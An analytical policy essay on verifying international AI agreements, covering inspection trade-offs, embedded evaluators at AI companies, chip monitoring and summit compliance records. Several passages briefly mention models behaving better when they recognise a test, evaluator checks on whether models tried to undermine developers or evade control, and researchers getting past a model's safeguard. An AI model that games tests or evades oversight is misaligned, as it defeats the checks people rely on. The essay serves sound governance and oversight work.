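In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states go on building weapons when an agreement would save both sides the expense. A state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why. But that much access can be dangerous, because inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

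In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret attempt to arm costs 0.5, has a 20% chance of success in each period, and is worth 10 if it succeeds. The state's average gain from cheating is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5, or 1.5. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to this state, and that the state loses this value if the monitor detects the attempt or the new weapon appears. If the monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability t, the expected loss is 3 × (0.2 + 0.8t). If future gains are not discounted, cheating has no net benefit once t reaches 37.5%. If the chance of success is 30%, t has to reach about 76%.

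Now suppose that inspections that detect more than half of all attempts to cheat would also reveal so much that the inspecting state would prefer to attack. In the first case, any detection rate from 37.5% to 50% supports an agreement, but in the second case no rate does. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, no matter how strong the temptation was.

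Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships because spies could count them without inspections, but they did not manage to limit their armies or air forces.

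### Is AI easier to inspect than weapons?

Inspections do the least damage when the banned item is large, slow to make, unlike anything civilian, and far from other secrets. By this standard, warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI hardware is more like warships, while AI software is more like cyber weapons.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the heat from data centres is hard to hide from infrared cameras on satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Many large data centres belong to companies rather than armies, so an inspector would see fewer military secrets there than at a missile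 base.

AI software is much harder to inspect safely than a missile, because someone with full access to a model could copy it. Counting chips does not establish what they are for, since the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a dangerous system.

It is also less clear what an inspector should measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a treaty can limit the range of a missile, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's report could be entirely accurate and still not show that its model is safe. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger.

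### Six kinds of check

| Check | A false claim it could expose | What the inspector learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | The company's framework sets a threshold for cyberattacks | Nothing that is not already public | In use |
| Outside audit | The company finished its tests before release | Internal records and how managers make decisions | Piloted |
| Access to the model | The model's safeguards block a known attack | The model's abilities and weak points | In use, with the developer's consent |
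| Evaluators inside the company | No model has tried to evade control during internal use | Unreleased models, training data, code and internal debates | Piloted |
| Protected whistleblowers | The records given to inspectors are complete | Only what the insider knows and reports | Governments promised channels in Paris; proposed for treaties |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | The state is not training a larger model | Where the chips are and, with some methods, what they are doing | Proposed |

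Reading documents takes little effort, and it is how outsiders noticed that companies had weakened their safety frameworks. But outsiders can't tell from a document alone whether a reported test score is true.

An auditor can compare a published report with internal records. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgment.

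More audits may follow. Six companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

Access to the model lets outsiders repeat a company's tests or devise better ones. Government institutes do this before some releases, and in August 2025 the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks. Competitors have a strong motive to find faults, but for the same reason a company is unlikely to show a competitor an unreleased model.

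### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

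Anthropic and OpenAI were nevertheless seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The dispute is a commercial version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the facts that reveal a model's risks can also help a competitor build its own.

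Anthropic announced its terms for METR ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

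Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These precautions seem reasonable, but they make it harder for METR staff to check their colleagues' conclusions.

Anthropic gives most of its other evaluators less freedom than METR, which is on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is on this tier. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

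A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began a month before the pledge, provides the best evidence of what deep access achieves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on results from unreleased models, data on computing power and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders could not have established these findings from published models alone.

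But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, since a faster race would increase the risks METR was studying. However, the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, as METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A friendly government may accept that, but Chinese officials have much less reason to trust a Californian non-profit that an American company invited in.

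OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will work there for four months and assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to undermine their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

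Apollo Research had proposed this approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which suggested that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Cotra had objected in September that companies did not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. The four claims partly address her objection. A single attempt at subversion in the records would be enough to refute the third claim. The second is harder to settle, because nobody has agreed how strong the tests must be.

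OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. This seems right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, and an evaluator with a narrow assignment is less likely to find a problem it wasn't told to look for.

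METR and Redwood Research had already learned how much depends on access when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. They praised the access they eventually received, but said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

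Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas an AI company chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which is a reason to doubt the present arrangement. Some evaluators also have other business with the company. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

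Secrets can also leak through evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they gather confidential material from several developers, and a serious leak would give every company a reason to deny them access.

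### Protected whistleblowers

An insider can expose a lie that the company's own records support. Wasil and colleagues take as a precedent the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which offers informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the informants received $83 million.

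Employees will use such a programme only if they feel safe. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, such fear could silence the people who would know if a company gave its evaluators incomplete records.

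The protection promised in Paris would help employees in the countries that signed, but it does little for people in the two countries that build most frontier models. A state determined to cheat could also stop its engineers from contacting a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to talk to an inspector without having to seek one out.

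### Monitoring chips and data centres

The main papers on verifying international agreements consider a harder opponent than a company guarding its trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to catch one:

- A state can use five of them without permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
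- Three need the other side's consent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Two need special hardware: chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses.

A cheat could evade any one of these methods, for instance by putting a data centre underground and pumping its heat into a lake, or by buying chips through shell companies, but evading them all at once is much harder.

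According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that a state is telling the truth about how it uses its declared chips and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

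Inspectors can check declared chips by accounting for their computing time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work on computers both sides trust, and compare power readings with what that work should need. If they can account for 6.9 million chip-hours, only 300,000 remain, so a forbidden training run that needs 2 million cannot have taken place there that month. But the state could spread the run over seven months or seven similar data centres, and better algorithms might reduce the chip-hours it needs. The inspectors' margin of error therefore has to be small across the whole country.

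The table combines time estimates by Scher and Thiergart with the judgments of Baker and colleagues about readiness.

| Method | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Now | The state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Now | Foreign inspectors need physical access |
| Register of chips and their owners | Within a year | Millions of chips are already in circulation |
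| Secure device added to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, 1 more to make and install | Each side must trust that the other has not built in a secret way round it |
| Secure location reporting in new chips | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace much of the existing stock | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Network taps and power sensors | After substantial further research | A state could probably get round the first versions |

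Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that secure new chips would take at least two years. That minimum has just passed, but the chips may not be ready. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that a state could get round the methods based on chips and attached devices until research had advanced considerably. They also did not claim that the methods available now would be enough, because nobody knows how well whistleblowers or interviews work against a state that chooses its accomplices carefully.

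The unfinished hardware is worth developing because it could weaken the trade-off between transparency and security. A sealed processor could run an agreed test on a model and release only the result, so the inspector would never see the model or its code. If this worked, a state could prove much more without giving a rival anything to copy. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a capable state trying to break into them. Each side would also need to trust the processor, which is difficult when one of them controls most of the supply of advanced chips.

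Leaders envisaged a verification institution in the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, but such an institution would have few finished tools today. Until the hardware is ready, Washington and Beijing could start with what each can count from outside, as the naval powers did in the 1920s. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but would not reliably find smaller ones. A limit on the largest sites might therefore need few inspections, but it would not reveal which models a state was training there or how carefully it was testing them.

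## What do older summits and reporting regimes suggest for the design of these?

Governments have kept summit promises fairly well when each promise named a specific act and they had to report on it at the next meeting. When they only had to send in a yearly form that nobody checked, about half of them didn't, and at least one used the form to hide a weapons programme. The AI summits produced one promise that had a deadline and that outsiders could check. It was made in Seoul, but governments never arranged to review it.

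### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 President Obama brought 47 countries together in Washington to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Three more summits followed, in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington (2016). Each ended with a general communiqué, but leaders also brought their own pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which did not need everyone's consent.

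In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next Nuclear Security Summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul.

By that month governments had carried out about 80% of the 67 national pledges from 2010, according to a count by the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-profits. In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 pledges from the first three summits and said countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. Obama said countries had removed or secured 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 sites, enough for 150 bombs.

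These figures probably overstate what the summits achieved. The world had nearly 2,000 tons of such material, most of it military, and the summits dealt mainly with the civilian part. The United States had also been retrieving uranium from foreign reactors for years before 2010, so some leaders were pledging what their officials had already planned. But the timing of Ukraine's last shipment suggests that the summits at least sped up this work.

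After 2016 the leaders stopped meeting. They left action plans to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and three other bodies, and officials from some of the countries formed a contact group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American non-profit, found that the number of countries holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2018 and was still 22 in 2023. That year it also found, for the first time, that security was getting worse in dozens of countries. The end of the summits is only one possible cause. The easiest removals were over by then, and relations with Russia, which had refused to attend in 2016, had collapsed. Still, the leaders had not replaced the deadline that each summit set.

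### The yearly declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations to reduce suspicion. The subjects now include high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine factories. The duty to file is politically binding, so governments accept it as an obligation but face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

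In most years, fewer than half of the scheme's members filed. The share was about 45% in 2018 and passed half only in the early 2020s. Many of the countries that don't file have few relevant laboratories, so the gaps are less serious than they look from the percentage alone.

The quality of the filings is a bigger problem. Some governments leave sections blank or report that they have nothing to declare. Most allow only other governments to read their forms, and the UN does not routinely translate them. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Moscow acknowledged only in 1992. No other member had the right to send inspectors. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose defence and business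 secrets.

Since 2006 a support unit of three or four people has collected the forms and helped governments fill them in, but it has no authority to judge whether the answers are true. The OECD is in a similar position with the Hiroshima reports, which it does not verify.

### How often G7 and G20 governments keep their promises

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tracked G7 promises since the 1990s and G20 promises since 2008. A summit can produce hundreds, so they select the most important ones and, before the next summit, check what each member has done. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers convert the average score to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

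On this scale the long-run average is about 75% for the G7 and 71% for the G20. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a government that had only started on every promise would still score 50%. A score of 75% could mean that members kept half of their promises and partly kept the other half. In an earlier study of economic promises from 1975 to 1989, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found an average of only 0.31 on a scale from −1 to +1, or about 65%.

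In 2007 John Kirton, who leads the Toronto group, and his colleagues studied the promises on health. They recommended that leaders define them better, set a one-year deadline, seek the World Health Organization's support and have health ministers meet as well. The evidence for such measures is mostly correlational, and leaders may be more willing to set deadlines for things they already intend to do.

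Compliance scores in general raise the same doubt. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. Suppose ten governments promise to appoint a contact for AI incidents, and eight were already planning to. If nine do it, compliance is 90%, but the promise has changed the behaviour of only one. If the ten make a harder promise that none was already planning to fulfil, and four keep it, compliance is only 40%, but four governments have changed their behaviour. A fair review therefore needs to record what each government or company was doing before it made the promise.

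### Participants and agenda

The nuclear summits changed hosts but kept the same subject, while the AI summits have changed both. The risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul dropped off the agenda before they were due.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco and colleagues suggest that past, present and future hosts plan together. A committee of the core countries would keep a multi-year plan for work on advanced AI, and the host would control only the agenda of the second track, on public benefits. Core countries would bid to host, the summit would move between regions, and members would choose each host two years ahead.

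The rule on hosts would have excluded Switzerland, which is not on the memo's suggested list of core countries. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues so that the major AI powers attend. The list includes no African or Latin American country, so hosting could not rotate to either region. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues propose a better arrangement in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, with a leading AI state and another country hosting each summit together. They also wanted governments to choose hosts two summits ahead, as has now happened with Geneva and the United Arab Emirates.

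The New Delhi Declaration supports the usual argument that large groups agree only on weak texts. On security, its endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Companies at the same summit were willing to name figures on other subjects, promising more than $250 billion of investment in infrastructure.

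The nuclear summits had about fifty participants and avoided much of this problem by using "gift baskets", which were joint pledges by those who wanted to do more. Everyone could still attend. This approach seems better suited to AI than a fixed core group, because the most capable countries are not always the most willing. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control but are not on the memo's list, while the United States and China are on the list and have signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. A gift basket would not bind the United States or China, but they could not block it.

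### A secretariat and a review

A summit can get promises kept without a secretariat. The nuclear summits had none, and leaders' personal representatives did the work between meetings. The G7 has none either, and a university tracks whether members keep their promises. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small permanent staff, yet compliance is poor. The nuclear summits did have scheduled meetings at which leaders would have to explain any failure to each other.

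Velasco and colleagues favour a small permanent team working alongside staff from each summit's host country. They advise against a full secretariat for now, because it would be expensive and hard to negotiate. Its location could also cause distrust if, for instance, it were housed at the OECD, to which China does not belong. They acknowledge that even modest structures carry a risk. Heads of government have put effort into these summits partly because they could shape them to suit their own country, and may lose interest if a committee decides everything.

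That risk is small if the team only keeps a public list of promises, with a date and a responsible person for each, and reports which ones are overdue. The host could no longer let earlier hosts' agreements be forgotten, but it would lose nothing else. Unlike the biological convention's support unit, the team should be free to name those who have missed a deadline or sent in an empty answer.

Shortly before the 2025 Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues argued that locking in existing promises might matter more than making stronger ones. They wanted the summits to become the main place where companies report on their safety frameworks. In November 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, had already held a trial of this, a conference where companies described their progress. Holding such a review before a deadline can show governments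 which companies are falling behind.

The nuclear summits were two years apart, which would be too long between reviews for AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends yearly summits with a technical meeting of ministers and experts in between. There is no such meeting between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could hold one in early 2027.

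### The Swiss plans

The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). She has therefore run an institution that is funded by many governments but not controlled by any one of them.

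Switzerland's budget for the 2027 AI summit is small. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the cost as about 6 million Swiss francs. Companies are supposed to contribute, as Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports, and the government has promised that sponsors will have no undue influence. That promise will be hard to keep if a sponsor's own earlier pledges are up for review. The simplest solution would be to accept no money from any company that has signed the Seoul commitments or the Paris Declaration.

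The Swiss want partnerships and initiatives that continue after the summit. Participants at a Zurich roundtable described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) also asked for tools that would remain useful afterwards, and thought Switzerland's strengths were trust and practical governance rather than size. But every host since Bletchley has announced new initiatives. The Swiss government does not appear to have planned a session on whether companies and states kept their earlier promises, though as a neutral host it is well placed to hold one.

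Swiss members of parliament from every party group have asked for a more ambitious summit and the money for it. Gerhard Andrey, one of them, writes in Inside IT that the government hesitated but now recommends accepting their motion. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the largest AI risks in Geneva, as they do for banking in Basel. He also suggests that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity could examine AI models independently, as the laboratory in Spiez does with chemical and biological agents. Other countries would have reason to trust a Swiss test, though the institute would still need developers to give it access.

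A review is still possible at Geneva, even though heads of state and government will not meet there as they did at the nuclear summits. Ministers responsible for AI know the subject better than those leaders do, and Kirton and his colleagues thought that meetings of health ministers would help G8 leaders keep their promises.

### Proposals for new institutions

Some of the best-known proposals would move the main decisions away from the summits.

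| Proposal | Who would run it | What it could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis: a standards body | Independent experts, industry and government, under US oversight | At first nothing, later a test before a model enters the US market | Chinese developers, and countries with no seat |
| Sam Altman: an international forum, and limits on how far AI may surpass people | The forum would be led by the US | Proof of safeguards before each new level | Nobody has defined the levels |
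| Dario Amodei: a regulator | The US government | Audits, waiting periods and bans on unsafe models | Congress has to pass a law |
| The Call for Control: an institution for standards and verification | UN members | Still to be negotiated | Speed, and American opposition |

Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published his plan in July 2026. A month earlier, the US commerce secretary had placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight, and it restored them only after two weeks of negotiation with no agreed procedure.

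Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under government supervision. His version would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the idea.

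Altman had proposed an international forum led by the United States earlier in November, while Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Both went further on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*, an Axios column, that Amodei's new plan includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, so that evaluators have time to examine the new model. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each limit.

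The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large developers can afford audits and embedded evaluators, but the many companies that adapt small models for business use cannot. Hassabis's exemptions partly address this objection, because a rule that applies only to frontier models falls on the companies best able to pay. VandeHei and Allen report another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. But this reply conflicts with the exemptions, since a regulator that exempts small developers will miss some of those dangers.

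The risk of capture also depends on who writes the tests. Hassabis wants a majority of independent experts on the board, which would help, but the companies would still fund it. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while governments only appear to act. He added that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because breaking them carried real penalties. The nuclear summits show that countries sometimes keep promises without penalties, but giving up a small stock of uranium is rarely a large sacrifice for a country, while a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Amodei's preference for a law seems right for the duties that cost companies the most.

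A law or standards body in Washington would leave other countries dependent on American decisions. TechCentral, a South African publication, objects that no African government would have a say in a body that could decide which models reach its market. Hassabis's plan would also let the US government keep its export powers, so officials could still cut off a foreign customer's access outside the agreed procedure. The best reply is that most countries already have no say, and a published test is at least more predictable than an overnight order. The body could also give foreign institutes seats on its board and share its results with the Network.

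Hassabis wants his tests to apply to frontier models from every country, but has not explained how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Losing the American market would be a weak threat to companies that earn little there. It would be even weaker for developers of open-weight models, because people can download those models whether or not they have passed the tests.

A UN institution could give those countries a voice, but it might take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it began work in 1957, which was quick for a treaty organisation. Several generations of frontier models appear in that time. Governments could shorten the wait by setting up the three functions named in the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* one at a time. To call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold, they need little more than a list of contacts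 and agreement on the threshold. The UN created its scientific panel and appointed the members in about six months. Verification would take much longer because many of the tools don't exist yet.

Support for the idea has grown. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have now signed the Call, and 17 states and ten developers have signed the Paris Declaration, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres planned a special summit in Bridgetown to discuss a framework to help countries build their own safety institutions. Gill said that rich countries have 500 computer incident response teams and the poorest countries have six. The organisers planned no negotiated text but expected pledges, so the meeting could use the method of the nuclear summits if someone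 records the pledges and checks on them a year later.

Hassabis also backed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Few governments would object to that principle, so agreeing to it may not change much. Signatories would need to commit to specific actions by set dates.

### A Paris promise rewritten for Geneva

In the Paris text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a reviewer in Geneva could not tell whether a company had kept the promise. It could read instead:

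> By 31 January 2027, each company that has signed will name its most capable model or state that it builds no frontier model. It will also publish what outside testing it allowed before it signed. By 30 April, an evaluator with no other business with the company will test the named model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and its tendency to evade human control. The evaluator will have at least 20 working days and access to a version without the usual safeguards. By 31 May, the evaluator will publish the main findings and mark anything the company has removed. A company that misses a date will publish its reasons. The signatories will review the results in Geneva on 21 June.

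The company's January statement establishes whom the promise covers. Hugging Face, for instance, mainly runs a platform for other people's models. Publishing the findings three weeks before the summit gives officials time to read them.

A reviewer could score the results as the Toronto researchers do: +1 for published findings, 0 for a test without publication and −1 for no test. Suppose that one of the nine companies on the Dutch list builds no frontier model, five publish on time, two test without publishing and one does nothing. The average for the remaining eight is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. This converts to 75%, about the same as the G7's score. The reviewer could then check records of earlier testing to see how much of this was new. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators, so they would probably need to change little to keep the promise. Mistral, which missed the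 Seoul deadline, might need to change much more.

Companies could object that there are too few qualified evaluators. The existing evaluators could not repeat work on the scale of METR's at Anthropic, or Apollo Research's at OpenAI, at every company by April. The promise therefore requires only two subjects and 20 days. Public institutes such as Britain's could do some of the tests.

A company could also weaken the promise by removing the most important findings from the report. The redaction marks would at least show that something was missing, and attendees in Geneva could ask the evaluator about it. If some signatories refuse such precise wording, the others can adopt it as a gift basket. France, which convened the Paris meeting, would then need to ask Switzerland for an hour in the programme.
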